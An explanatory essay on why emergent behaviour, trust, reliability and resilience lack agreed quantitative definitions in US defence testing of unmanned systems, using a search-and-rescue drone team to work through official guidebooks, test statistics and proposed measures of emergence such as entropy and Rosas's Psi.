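# Why emergent behaviour, trust, reliability and resilience lack agreed quantitative definitions in the testing of unmanned systems

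## What must a tester of unmanned systems put into numbers?

An unmanned system is a vehicle or robot with no person aboard, such as a small drone, robot lorry, uncrewed boat or undersea vehicle. A person may steer it from a distance, or it may steer itself. Before an armed force, a coastguard or a rescue service relies on one, it wants to know what the system can do and how often it will fail. Testers find this out through test and evaluation. They run the system under chosen conditions (the test), then judge from the results whether it meets its requirements and suits its mission (the evaluation).

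Testers can easily measure properties such as speed, weight, and the distance at which a camera can pick out a car. Emergent behaviour, trust, reliability and resilience are harder to quantify. Engineers, psychologists and statisticians have proposed many measures for each, but testers have not agreed on a quantitative definition of any of them that holds across different systems and missions.

A mountain rescue service might have six small camera drones and one operator. When a walker is missing in two square kilometres of hillside, the operator draws the search boundary on a tablet and launches the drones. The drones divide the ground among themselves, fly their own routes, keep clear of one another and flag anything in their pictures that looks like a person. The operator checks each flagged picture, decides whether to send the ground party, and can recall all six drones.

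### Developmental and operational testing

Engineers do developmental testing while they are still building the system. They might run one drone's motor on a bench, test the person-detecting software on ten thousand stored photographs, or fly two drones towards each other to see whether they turn away in time. They control the conditions tightly so they can find faults and trace them to a cause.

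Operational testing comes later and concerns the finished product in the hands of its users. US law, as paraphrased in AcqNotes' *Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)*, describes a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine effectiveness and suitability. Roughly, a system is effective if its users can accomplish the mission with it, and suitable if they can keep it in service. US Department of Defense (DoD) Instruction 5000.98 (DoD, 2024) requires a system that represents what the factory will deliver, trained operators, and the full range of environments the system will meet, including extremes. For the search drones, that would mean testing with the rescue service's own operators on a wet hillside at dusk, using batteries that are already a season old.

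In practice the two overlap. DoD (2023), in an extract from its general instruction on testing, also calls for real operators to run whole scenarios in a controlled setting during developmental tests, so that problems with the interface turn up before the operational test. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) goes further and calls for testing as a continuum from early research until after delivery, since developers may update the software weekly or even daily. Any figure describes the version of the software that was tested, and somebody has to show that it still holds after an update.

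### From a requirement to a pass mark

A tester's numbers usually come from a need. The rescue service, for example, needs to find missing people quickly. Somebody turns that need into a requirement, such as that the team shall search two square kilometres within 40 minutes. The requirement then needs a measure, perhaps the minutes from launch until the cameras have covered 95% of the ground, and a threshold, the value at which the system passes, here 40 minutes. DoD wants operational testers to begin planning early enough to influence the wording of requirements, so that they are "measurable and testable".

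DoD separates measures of performance, which suit a component such as an image-recognition program, from measures of effectiveness, which describe the whole system on its mission. The share of people that the software detects in stored photographs is a measure of performance, while the share of searches in which the team finds the walker within the hour is a measure of effectiveness. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of modules and systems may not correlate directly with operational performance. The software could score well on stored photographs of people standing on open grass and still miss a walker lying under a bush.

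Even a measure of the whole system can miss what its users care about. In *The System Engineering and Test (TSET) Approach for Unprecedented Systems* (2009), Weiss, Roberts and Cross write that evaluators declared the Predator, an American unmanned aircraft, not operationally effective or suitable, yet it counted as an immediate success because it could send back live video. They conclude that testers need room to discover what a new system is good for, outside a strict pass/fail test. But they also suggest that earlier experiments might have removed many of the initial glitches and let the Predator pass, so the case doesn't show that the evaluators measured the wrong things.

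### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person makes the decisions and the machine carries out commands. An automated machine performs a fixed task, such as holding a height of 60 metres or flying a back-and-forth pattern that the operator drew. Autonomy is the ability of a system to pursue goals while operating independently of external control. For example, an autonomous drone works out its own flight pattern and changes it when fog fills a valley.

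The border between automation and autonomy is blurred. DoD's guidebook excludes "automatic systems without complex rules", so its scope depends heavily on what counts as "complex". A machine can also move from one side of the border to the other. DoD describes a person as "in the loop" when the system needs their decision to proceed, "on the loop" when they supervise and step in if something goes wrong, and "out of the loop" when the system runs without them. The search operator is on the loop for the flying and in the loop for the decision to send the ground party. If a ridge blocks the radio link, the operator is out of the loop for both. A tester has to examine all of these arrangements and the switches between them, including the case in which the system depends on a human to intervene and nobody does.

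When an operator is in continuous control, the tester gets a good deal of evidence without instruments. A pilot who swerves can explain afterwards that there was a cable in the way, and the pilot's training and flying hours give some indication of how they will cope with untested situations. When a drone swerves by itself, the tester has only the flight path and whatever the drone's computer recorded. DoD therefore recommends building instruments into the software to log the sensor readings, the machine's internal picture of its surroundings and the path to each decision. With such a log, a tester can tell a coding error from poor training data or a faulty sensor. But DoD concedes that the volume of data may overwhelm the analysts, and that the logs may still not make AI components understandable. Weiss and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that limits on power and size may also leave small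 vehicles sending less data to the tester just as they start making more decisions alone.

The operator also corrects errors. DoD describes the "sanity check" that a human applies to information from the system, and treats the operator as an independent layer of safety. The failure record of a piloted aircraft leaves out the errors that its pilots caught in time. Without a pilot, the same airframe and sensors may have quite a different record, so the old figures don't carry over. A supervisor replaces only part of the pilot's correction. DoD gives the example of missile defence, where a human operator may have too little time to respond or may trust the system blindly. One person watching six drones could face similar problems.

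Autonomy also makes the requirement harder to write. DoD gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects in its workspace while it picks up a tool. A human operator would need only to be told to mind the other things on the bench. For the arm, a requirement that it shall not contact objects contradicts the requirement that it shall grasp the tool. If the engineers instead list the objects to avoid, the list cannot include everything that might turn up. If they leave out the detail as untestable, the designer no longer knows what to build and the tester has nothing to test against.

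### The four parts of a quantitative definition

To define a quantity, a tester has to specify the property, the scale or unit, the measuring procedure, and the conditions under which the number holds. The endurance of a single drone is an easy case, and the example definition below uses invented but plausible values.

| Part | Endurance of one search drone |
|---|---|
| Property | Time in the air on one battery charge, with enough left to fly home |
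| Unit | Minutes |
| Procedure | Charge the battery fully, take off, fly a fixed circuit at 8 metres per second and a height of 60 metres, and stop the clock when the charge falls to 20% |
| Conditions | Air at 15 °C, wind below 5 metres per second, standard camera aboard, battery with fewer than 50 charges behind it |

Without the last two rows, "31 minutes" would be hard to interpret. A manufacturer might get that figure by hovering the drone without a camera in a warm hangar until the battery died, and a buyer who flew the same drone into a cold wind would get a much shorter flight.

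The threshold must also be defined precisely. Suppose the requirement is 30 minutes and five test flights last 31.2, 30.6, 31.9, 30.9 and 31.4 minutes. The average is 31.2 minutes and the standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is about 0.5 minutes. Every flight lasted longer than 30 minutes, but whether the drone has passed depends on which quantity must reach 30 minutes.

If it refers to the average flight, the tester calculates how low the true average might plausibly be. Assuming that flight times follow a bell curve, the lower limit at 95% confidence is 31.2 − 2.13 × 0.5/√5, or about 30.7 minutes, so the drone passes.

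If the rescue service wants nine flights in ten to last at least 30 minutes, the tester needs a lower limit for individual flights. With only five flights, the limit from standard statistical tables, again at 95% confidence, is 31.2 − 3.41 × 0.5, or about 29.5 minutes, so the tester cannot yet say that the drone passes. Ten flights with the same average and scatter would reduce the multiplier to 2.36 and raise the limit to just above 30 minutes, because the tester would have more data about the same drone.

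### Repeatability and validity

A measure must be repeatable and valid. It is repeatable if the same procedure under the same conditions gives results that vary too little to affect the decision. A variation of half a minute is tolerable when the threshold is 30 minutes and the drone averages 35, but too large for choosing between two drones that differ by ten seconds. A measure is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

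Software that learns from data makes tests hard to repeat in a way that batteries do not. In its manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD (2024) notes that repeated training on the same inputs can produce different models. For the tester, a drone with retrained software is therefore a new system. Even if the software stays the same, a gust at launch might lead the six drones to divide the hillside differently, which would change everything that follows. DoD suggests combining live vehicles with simulation to replay a particular scenario. This helps, but the result applies only to the simulation until someone checks it in the field.

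Validity and repeatability can also conflict. The percentage of ground that the cameras photograph may be nearly the same on every run, but the team could photograph every square metre and still miss a walker under a tree. Hiding a dummy on the hillside and recording whether the drones find it is much closer to the mission, but each flight yields only a yes or no. If the team finds the dummy in 16 of 20 searches, the success rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. A second set of 20 searches could easily give 65% or 90% with no change in the drones. To narrow the interval, the tester has to fly many more searches, and the result will still apply only to hillsides and weather like those in the trial.

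### The four troublesome properties

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a whole system's behaviour that is hard or impossible to predict from its parts, as when all six drones crowd over one gully although no rule tells them to. Trust is a person's attitude towards relying on a system when the outcome is uncertain and matters to them. It shows when the operator must decide whether to believe the drones have correctly marked a slope as empty. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, such as the probability that the team completes a 40-minute search without a breakdown. Resilience is the ability to keep or regain useful performance after a disturbance, such as the loss of two drones halfway through the search.

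Endurance was easy to measure because it is a property of one machine and the tester can choose the conditions in advance. Trust depends on the operator, so two operators may trust identical drones to different degrees. Crowding over a gully involves the whole team, so a tester who examines the drones one at a time will never see it. A reliability figure depends on which hillsides and what weather the team will meet. A resilience figure depends on which disturbance the tester picks and how much searching still counts as useful.

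## What do official testing documents define, and what do they leave open?

A tester looking for a definition of any of these four properties would probably start with official guidance. Since 2010, the US Department of Defense has produced plans and guidebooks, and held workshops, on testing unmanned and autonomous systems. A research plan may leave a gap as work to be funded, but a guidebook for working testers should specify what to measure.

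### The documents of 2010

*Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation* (Ferreira, Medvidović and colleagues, 2010) describes a three-day workshop at Fort Hood, Texas, in August 2009. Demand for unmanned aircraft was growing quickly. Excluding the small Raven drone, these aircraft flew nearly 165,000 hours for US forces in the 2006 fiscal year and more than 258,000 in 2007. University researchers asked Army, Navy and Air Force developers and testers of unmanned systems to name their main difficulties, then grouped the answers into 14 challenges.

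The list includes emergent behaviour, described as the risk of unintended consequences. It does not name trust, reliability or resilience, though the entries on safety and risk assessment are closely related. Two other entries concern data. Evaluators sometimes did not know what they wanted from a test, so they asked for everything, and testers then had more data than they could properly evaluate. Missing definitions would make both problems worse. A tester who doesn't know how to calculate resilience can't tell which readings from a flight are needed to measure it, so it is safest to keep them all.

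As a partial remedy, Ferreira and colleagues suggested an ontology for testing, a formal list of the field's concepts and the relations between them, so that everyone would use words the same way. They also noted that emergent properties may be planned and welcome, but offered no measure of emergent properties, whether welcome or unwelcome.

In the same year Tenorio, a systems analyst with long experience at White Sands Missile Range, presented a draft roadmap for research on testing unmanned systems, which had no official approval. Its aim was testing that would raise confidence in systems that are "effective, suitable, survivable, and safe". These are established terms in weapons testing, but emergent behaviour, trust, reliability and resilience fit them only loosely. Reliability belongs under suitability, since users can't keep a drone in service if it keeps breaking down. Survivability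 overlaps with resilience, but a drone that returns with a broken camera has survived without finishing its search.

Tenorio expected testers to deal with single machines until 2014, teams from 2015 to 2019, and machines collaborating in complex surroundings from 2020 to 2025. On that schedule, they had about a decade to work out how to measure a group like the six search drones. He also warned that the draft was not based on clearly understood methods for testing autonomy.

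### Definitions in words, 2015

Five years later, a working group drawn from the US armed services and defence laboratories set out the research it wanted in the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015). It attached a list of 20 defined terms, which includes trust but not emergent behaviour or reliability. Resilience has a short definition under the heading of requirements.

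The group wrote that trust "is not a trait of the system" but the system's standing in people's minds, based on what they have seen of it. Following a 2004 paper by Lee and See on trust in automation, it treated trust as an attitude in situations of uncertainty and vulnerability. Too much trust leads operators to misuse automation, while too little leads them not to use it. Under this definition, a tester should examine the operator as well as the drones, but the group did not specify what to ask the operator, what scale to record the answer on, or how much trust would be too much. Its statement that "Trust includes measures of trust and both system and operational trust" is circular and does not fill these gaps.

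The group wrote that resilience "enables systems to recover from unanticipated disruptions". This definition sets no limit on recovery time, so a search team that loses two drones is resilient whether it finishes two minutes or an hour late. "Unanticipated" is also awkward, because a tester has to plan a disturbance to measure the recovery. The group defined robustness separately, as the ability to cope with errors or unforeseen situations. But a tester on the ground might not be able to tell whether a drone held its course through a gust, which would be robustness, or drifted off and came back, which would be resilience.

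The group mainly raised questions about emergent behaviour. It asked how designers could limit harmful patterns. Because seemingly insignificant factors can trigger these patterns, it also asked how anyone could build a test environment realistic enough to reveal them.

The group argued that several aspects of success had no established metrics because of "state-space explosion". The number of situations a system can be in grows so fast with each added factor that nobody can examine them all. Suppose that ten features of a hillside search matter, such as wind, light, slope and the number of drones still flying, and that each has five possible values. That makes 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At 20 searches a day, the rescue service would need more than 1,300 years to try each one once, and an eleventh feature would multiply that time by five.

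The working group claimed that existing certification removes the need for trust because testers exercise every possible operational situation in advance. A few pages later, it called the belief that anyone tests current software exhaustively a "misguided assumption". The second statement is much more plausible. If it is right, the officials who approve military systems have always had to trust them to some extent, and autonomy has widened the existing gap between the situations testers cover and those a system could meet.

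The group also listed measures it wanted developed, including measures of the operator's workload and situational awareness, the system's performance compared with a human operator's, and how well ten or more machines work together. It also asked for a level of confidence in the system that testers could demonstrate.

### The workshops and the problem of coverage

The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, says it held its first workshop on testing autonomous systems in 2015 to identify the challenges. It held further workshops in 2019 and 2022 to collect lessons and good practice. The workshop reports of 2016 and 2019 include requests for new measures, including measures of trust and coverage. Coverage is how much of the range of possible situations a test has sampled.

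Coverage is a fraction, and the difficulty is in choosing what to divide by. If the rescue service flies 50 test searches, it has tried about 0.0005% of the 9.8 million combinations of settings. It could instead count pairs of settings, such as strong wind with poor light, or steep ground with only four drones left. Ten features make 45 pairs of features, each with 25 combinations of settings, or 1,125 in all. Every search tries 45 of these, and 50 well-chosen searches are enough to include them all.

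The same 50 flights give a coverage of 0.0005% or 100%, and both figures are correct. The 100% figure is more useful if most failures come from two features acting together. But it would be dangerously misleading if the drones miss walkers only when fog, dusk and the loss of two drones coincide, because 50 flights can include only a fraction of such three-way combinations. A tester would have to know how the system fails before choosing between the figures, but the test was meant to find that out.

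### The guidebook for AI-enabled systems, February 2025

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "calibrated trust" and emergent behaviour in its executive summary among the areas where testing will be critical if developers are to avoid costly rework. Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. To measure it, a tester needs to measure both the operator's trust and the system's ability on scales that can be compared.

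The same summary explains why the second quantity is hard to determine. An AI model's outputs can be unpredictable in practice, can change with small changes to the input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data. The department concludes that this makes it difficult for evaluators to generalise from particular tests. A tester who doesn't know how well the search software will do on the next hillside can't tell whether the operator trusts it too much.

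### The glossary of September 2025

The guidebook on autonomous systems followed seven months later. DoD gave it a long glossary as a common reference, which partly provides the shared language that Ferreira and colleagues wanted. The guidebook describes the entries as definitions "in use" rather than immutable facts.

DoD now has an entry for emergent behaviour, taken from a course for its testers. The entry defines it as coherent patterns that would be "difficult, if not impossible, to predict" from the parts. The crowding over one gully would qualify if nobody could easily have foreseen it. The definition sets no threshold for how difficult the prediction must be, and it gives no way to tell whether one team shows more emergent behaviour than another.

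Trust, reliability and resilience have no glossary entries, but this doesn't prove that DoD has no definitions of them. Reliability is an old engineering term, and the writers may have left it out because textbooks already define it. However, the glossary isn't limited to unfamiliar words, since it defines "algorithm" and "robot". For trust and resilience, the writers could have copied the 2015 definitions.

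The glossary does define measures that a tester can calculate, but they apply to software components. Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. Precision is the share of the software's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 stored photographs show a person, and that the search software flags 30 photographs, 18 of them correctly. Its accuracy is then 98.6%, its precision 60% and its recall 90%.

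| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (18 correct flags + 968 empty photographs correctly left alone) / 1,000 | 98.6% |
| Precision | 18 / 30 | 60% |
| Recall | 18 / 20 | 90% |

An exact formula can still mislead. Software that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 98%, because 980 of the photographs are empty. But two testers with the same photographs and software output will always get the same figures, and they can then argue about which figure matters to the walker. Their figures agree because somebody has already marked each photograph with the right answer. Nobody has comparable answers for how much an operator should trust the system, or for how much emergent behaviour occurred in an afternoon's search.

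The definition of "autonomy" also changed between 2015 and 2025. The 2015 working group reserved the term for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. DoD's later definition drops that condition, and its guidebook covers both systems that run on complex hand-written rules and systems that learn from data. Search drones that follow a few thousand such rules might count as automated under the first definition and autonomous under the second. An average failure rate for "autonomous drones" could therefore cover different machines in 2015 and 2025, even if everyone agreed on what a failure was.

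### Trust and trustworthiness

In the body of the guidebook, DoD separates trust from trustworthiness. It treats trust as a trait of the person, which varies with experience, education, training and personality, and trustworthiness as a feature of the system, which testers can measure "more objectively". Commanders are to manage differences in trust through education and training, while testers find out when the system works well, when it doesn't, and where they remain uncertain.

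This makes the tester's job more manageable, because the tester can report how often the drones find the dummy regardless of what the operators think of them. The separation was already implicit in 2015, when the working group wrote that trust is not a trait of the system. DoD added a list of what makes a system trustworthy, starting with effective performance. The system must also be safe, secure, reliable, available and maintainable. People must be able to understand it and to take control when something goes wrong, and it should report problems it cannot handle.

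A tester could measure several of these separately, but DoD's list has no rule for combining them. Suppose one version of the search software fails in 2 of 100 searches, both times without warning the operator, while another fails in 5 but warns the operator in 4 of those. A rescue service that can send out a ground party after a warning would probably prefer the second version, which has only one silent failure, while a service with nobody to send might prefer the first, which fails less often. To turn the list into a single score of trustworthiness, somebody would have to decide how many failures with a warning are as bad as one silent failure, and the answer would differ between missions.

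The guidebook includes methods for measuring personal trust in some cases, but in the executive summary DoD concedes that its models and measures for human-autonomy teams "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Such measures have to capture cases where the team fails even though the software works. In the search-drone example, the software might flag the missing walker, but the operator, after ten false alarms in a row, understandably dismisses the picture. The team has then failed, yet the detection still counts as a success when recall is calculated.

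The requests made in 2015 and at the workshops have thus been only partly met. DoD still lists test adequacy and coverage among 13 challenges for testers, and it still complains about inconsistent and untestable requirements, as the working group did ten years earlier.

### Rules that require the properties anyway

Defence officials have written these properties into rules without agreed measures for them. Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2012 and was revised in 2023. The extract that DoD prints in the guidebook requires realistic testing of such weapons, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", and repeated cyber tests to verify that the weapon is "resilient and survivable in contested cyberspace". DoD also recommends the directive's principles for autonomous systems that are not weapons.

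The extract sets no pass mark for either property. A tester can comply by doing an analysis and writing it up, and the senior officials who review the weapon before it enters service must then judge whether the analysis was good enough. Omitting a pass mark may be sensible when nobody knows what it should be, but it means two programmes could do very different amounts of work and both report that they had analysed emergent behaviour.

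International agreement has not produced numerical definitions either. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the US State Department issued in 2023, has the support of 58 states, including Britain, France, Japan and Australia. Russia, China and India are among those that have not endorsed it. By DoD's account, the declaration calls on states to give military AI explicit, well-defined uses and to test it rigorously within those uses for as long as it is in service. States should also be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that does not behave as intended. These commitments are relevant to emergent behaviour and trustworthiness, but they are principles, and a British and an American tester could both follow them and still report results that cannot be compared. A state can also endorse "appropriate and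 rigorous" testing without accepting another state's view of how much is enough, which may help to explain why so many have endorsed the declaration.

### The four properties against the four parts

The table below shows which parts of a quantitative definition the official documents give for each of the four properties. It draws on the 2015 definitions, the September 2025 glossary, and the procedures mentioned in the body of the later guidebook.

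| | Property defined? | Unit or scale | Procedure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent behaviour | In words, 2025 | None | "Analysis", for weapons | None |
| Trust | In words, 2015; no entry in 2025 | None | Methods for some cases, 2025 | Uncertainty and vulnerability, of no stated degree |
| Reliability | No entry in either year | None | Growth curves fitted to test data, 2025 | Most such models leave out changes in the environment |
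| Resilience | In words, 2015; no entry in 2025 | None | Repeated cyber tests, for weapons | "Unanticipated disruptions" of no stated kind or size |

A "None" in the table means only that the definition does not supply that part. Each programme can still set its own unit and conditions, which may differ from another programme's. Many presumably do set them, since a drone contract has to cover how often the drone may break down. None of the definitions includes a threshold either, which is partly deliberate, as DoD prefers policy based on outcomes and processes to policy based on metrics.

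Official testing documents define reliability least well of the four terms, but it is probably in the best position because testers can use a definition and a unit from ordinary engineering. Emergent behaviour has the newest definition, but the documents provide almost nothing beyond it.

The table describes the position in September 2025. DoD intends to revise the guidebook fairly often and has promised a separate part on test ranges, tools and organisations, but that part would not define a unit of resilience. The department, now called the Department of War, describes its continuing work on autonomous systems as gathering best practices and lessons learned, which was already the purpose of the workshops in 2019 and 2022.

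## Can emergent behaviour be defined well enough to measure?

The official definition of emergent behaviour, a pattern that is difficult or impossible to predict from the parts, combines three ideas that philosophers keep separate. The pattern might be impossible to derive from the parts, even with complete knowledge of them. It might be derivable, but only by running the system or simulating it step by step. Or it might surprise an observer. A tester would have to look for each in a different way.

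### Strong emergence, weak emergence and surprise

A strongly emergent property has effects that nobody could work out from the parts, even in principle, although the state of the parts fixes the property completely. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, give the example of consciousness arising from a network of neurons. Many scientists doubt that strong emergence exists. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, report that one critic found it "uncomfortably like magic".

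Strong emergence, meaning behaviour that cannot be derived even in principle from a system's parts and conditions, may matter in the philosophy of mind, but drone testers can probably ignore it. If six search drones crowd over one gully, the causes lie in their software, their sensor readings and the weather, and an engineer with complete records could replay the event. If the replay came out differently, the engineer would look for a missing record rather than conclude that the crowding was impossible to derive.

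Weak emergence is closer to what testers worry about. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a system's pattern weakly emergent when the parts generate it in such a complicated way that nobody can derive it without simulating every step. If a single drone flies back and forth along strips of known length, an engineer can calculate when it will reach the far corner without simulating the flight. If six drones redivide the ground whenever two of them turn to avoid each other, the engineer may have to simulate the whole search.

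This definition covers too much. The exact position of the third drone after 20 minutes may also be impossible to find without a simulation, yet nobody would call it an emergent pattern. The definition also doesn't allow for degrees of emergence, and an engineer who fails to find a way to predict a behaviour without simulation hasn't shown that none exists. It does imply that somebody must run the system to find out what it does, but testers already do that.

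Whether a behaviour is surprising depends on the observer. An observer's prior knowledge can affect whether a phenomenon appears emergent, which *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (Abrahão and Zenil, 2021) names as a challenge for any definition. The programmer who wrote the rule that the drones should look again wherever they find a faint heat reading might expect them to gather over a gully full of sheep, but the operator, who has never seen that rule, might be very surprised.

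### Six machines in a circle

Vega and Nowzari, engineers at George Mason University, tried to make the observer's role explicit. They start with what an outsider can record, such as each machine's position over time. They then calculate a few summary numbers from the positions and define a group behaviour as a range of values for those numbers.

Their running example is "milling", in which six machines travel around a circle. The formation's circle score is the difference between the farthest and nearest machines' distances from the centre, divided by the nearest machine's distance. A perfect circle scores 0. The machines are milling if their average speed is above zero and their circle score is 0. In one simulation, machines that started in random positions began milling after about 100 seconds.

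Real drones would never score exactly 0. If six drones orbit a gully at 50 metres and each position is wrong by up to a metre, the score could reach (51 − 49)/49, or about 0.04. A tester would therefore need to set a tolerance, say 0.1, and a minimum duration. Adding these and stating the flying conditions would complete a quantitative definition of one pattern, so two testers with the same flight records would agree on whether the drones milled.

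They could still disagree on whether the milling was emergent. Vega and Nowzari describe four mechanisms that could produce the same circle, and do not classify all four the same way.

| What moves the six machines | Class |
|---|---|
| They are all attached to one rotating object, like toy ducks on a merry-go-round | No emergence |
| Each follows a fixed path or an outside force, whatever the others do | Nominal emergence |
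| Each turns one way if it sees another machine ahead, and the other way if it doesn't | Weak emergence |
| Each runs a controller that an engineer designed to form a circle around a target | Weak emergence |

An observer with only the flight paths cannot tell these cases apart. Vega and Nowzari propose more generally that, for any behaviour that arises through one type of emergence, some other mechanism could produce the same observable behaviour through the type below it. A tester who wants to classify a behaviour by its type of emergence therefore needs to know how the machines work internally as well as where they went.

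Their weak emergence is also much broader than Bedau's, because it requires only that each machine's movement depend on the others. Two drones that steer apart by a simple rule would qualify, and so would a circle that an engineer planned and everyone expected. Since the search drones always keep clear of one another, all their searches would fall into the same class. The classification was meant to help researchers explain what they mean by "emergence", and it might do that, but it wouldn't help a rescue service compare two teams of drones.

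### Testing for a surprise

If emergence means surprise, a behaviour stops being emergent once people learn to expect it. Vega and Nowzari discuss an objection from Carlos Gershenson, who studies self-organising systems, that emergence would then be "a measure of our ignorance". They agree that a classification shouldn't change as knowledge grows, and conclude that people must define emergence relative to a particular body of knowledge.

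Before a trial, a tester could ask the engineers and operators to write a dated list of every group behaviour they expect. Any group behaviour not on the list would count as a surprise for that trial, even if people later came to understand it. A test can therefore use surprise as a criterion, even though a behaviour stops being surprising once people expect it, as long as the tester records the expectations first.

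However, the result would depend on the list as well as the drones. If the first tester recorded crowding over the gully as a surprise, a second tester could read the report, add crowding to the list, watch the drones do the same thing and count no surprises. A developer could also keep the count low by writing a vague list, because an entry such as "The drones may gather in places" would cover almost anything.

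The count is more useful for estimating how much the list leaves out. A simple statistical method for this is Good–Turing estimation, which ecologists also use to estimate how many species they have yet to find. The expected number of new behaviours in the next search is roughly the number of behaviours seen exactly once so far, divided by the number of searches. If 50 searches produce seven unexpected behaviours, four of which occurred only once, the estimate is 4/50, or about one new behaviour every 12 searches. This assumes that the next searches resemble the first 50, and it does not predict whether the next new behaviour will be a harmless detour or a mid-air collision.

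### The fall in entropy

Other researchers have looked for a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. In *Quantitative Emergence*, Mnif and Müller-Schloer (2006) define emergence as the formation of order from disorder through self-organisation. People can often see this happening, and Mnif and Müller-Schloer wanted a machine to recognise it too. They measure emergence as the fall in the entropy of a chosen attribute.

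Entropy, in this sense, is a measure of how unpredictable an attribute is. Take a swarm of 48 drones and choose their heading as the attribute. Divide the compass into eight equal sectors and count the share of drones, p, flying in each. The entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the sectors that contain any drones. If six drones fly in every sector, each p is 1/8 and the entropy is 3 bits. This means that someone would need three yes-or-no questions to find out which way a particular drone is flying, halving the possibilities each time. If all 48 drones then turn north, nobody needs to ask anything and the entropy is 0. The swarm's emergence score is the difference between the two, 3 − 0 = 3 bits.

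The score is easy to calculate, but it depends on choices the tester makes before the flight. With 16 sectors instead of eight, the same manoeuvre scores 4 bits instead of 3. Dividing by the maximum possible score would give 100% in both cases, but the percentages can differ when the alignment is imperfect. If the drones end up spread evenly across one of the eight sectors, they score 3 out of 3, but with 16 sectors they occupy two and score 3 out of 4. The score also depends on where the sector boundaries lie. If a boundary lies at 45° and half the drones fly at 44° and half at 46°, the entropy is 1 bit although they are practically parallel.

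Changing the number of sectors can even reverse the result. Suppose two tight columns, one flying north-east and one south-west, merge into a looser group heading roughly north-east. With eight sectors, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0 because the whole group fits into one sector. With 32 sectors, the entropy rises from 1 bit to 2 because the columns occupied two sectors and the looser group occupies four. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen make the general point that changing the "graining" of a description can make the same system look self-organising or self-disorganising.

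Small teams add a statistical difficulty. Six drones cannot fill eight sectors, so the entropy of a single snapshot cannot reach 3 bits. If the drones fly in random directions, it averages only about 2.0 bits. A tester who assumes that disorder means 3 bits would therefore attribute about 1 bit of emergence to random flight.

A fall in entropy also gives little information about how the order arose or whether it is desirable. If an operator orders all 48 drones to turn north, they score 3 bits without organising themselves. They also score 3 bits if they align in the wrong direction and leave the search area. If half fly north and half fly south, towards each other, the entropy is 1 bit and they still score 2 bits.

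Fisch, Janicke and colleagues later refined the approach in *Quantitative Emergence* (2010) with divergence measures, which express how far one distribution is from another. If a whole swarm switches from flying north to flying south, the entropy stays at 0, but a suitable divergence between the two sets of headings is large. This would help a tester detect a change of direction, but the tester would still have to specify the right direction to detect a wrong one.

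Much of this criticism matters less for the detectors' original purpose. Mnif and Müller-Schloer intended them for a supervising program that monitors a self-organising system and can intervene. *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing* (Richter, Mnif and colleagues, 2006) describes a general design for such a supervisor, meant to react to group behaviour that is "sometimes completely unexpected". For an alarm inside one system, an engineer can choose the attribute and sectors once and learn from experience which values indicate trouble. But a rescue service comparing two manufacturers' swarms would need both manufacturers to make the same choices.

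### Comparing the whole with its parts

Rosas and colleagues proposed a measure intended to capture the idea that a whole can be more than the sum of its parts. It uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When two lamps are each on half the time, seeing one gives 1 bit of information about the other if they always match and none if they are unrelated.

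The tester first decides what counts as a part, say one robot, and records the state of every part at regular intervals. Next, the tester chooses a whole-system variable, V, that can be calculated from the parts, such as the centre of the group. The score, Ψ (psi), is then

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part now; V later)

where I stands for mutual information and the sum includes every part. In words, it is the information that the whole carries about its own future, minus the total of what each part separately carries about that future. Rosas and colleagues prove that a score above zero is sufficient for causal emergence as they define it, which requires V to help predict the future in a way that no single part does.

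Suppose that two robots each have a lamp that goes on and off at random, except that the lamps either always match or always differ. Let V be whether they match. Knowing V now is enough to predict V later with certainty, which gives 1 bit of information. One lamp alone gives no information about whether the two match, so each lamp contributes 0, and Ψ is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If V stayed the same at each step with a probability of only 90%, Ψ would fall to about 0.53 bits.

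If the lamps of ten robots all show the same bit, V, which never changes during a run, the whole again carries 1 bit about its own future, but each robot carries that bit too. The formula subtracts the shared bit ten times, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. Rosas and colleagues warn that a negative score is inconclusive. Emergence may be absent, or the parts may share so much information that the subtraction hides it.

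They tried the measure on a computer model of flocking, in which ten simulated birds fly towards the flock's centre, align with their neighbours and avoid the nearest one. With the centre of the flock as V, the score was positive when the birds' tendency to avoid each other was moderate. The measure failed to detect emergence when they avoided each other so strongly that they scattered, because the flock's centre was then hard to predict from its own past. It also failed when they didn't avoid each other at all. The flock was then tight and its centre was easy to predict, but too much of the information about the centre was duplicated across the individual birds.

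Ψ can also be positive when the robots never interact. Suppose somebody sets each of two robots' lamps on or off at random, and the lamps then stay as they are. Whether the lamps match now determines whether they match later, but neither lamp alone gives any information about the match, so Ψ is again 1 bit. Or suppose ten drones wander independently along parallel lines. Their positions follow a bell curve, and each drone's position has a correlation of 0.9 with its own position a moment earlier. With the average position as V, the formula gives about 0.6 bits.

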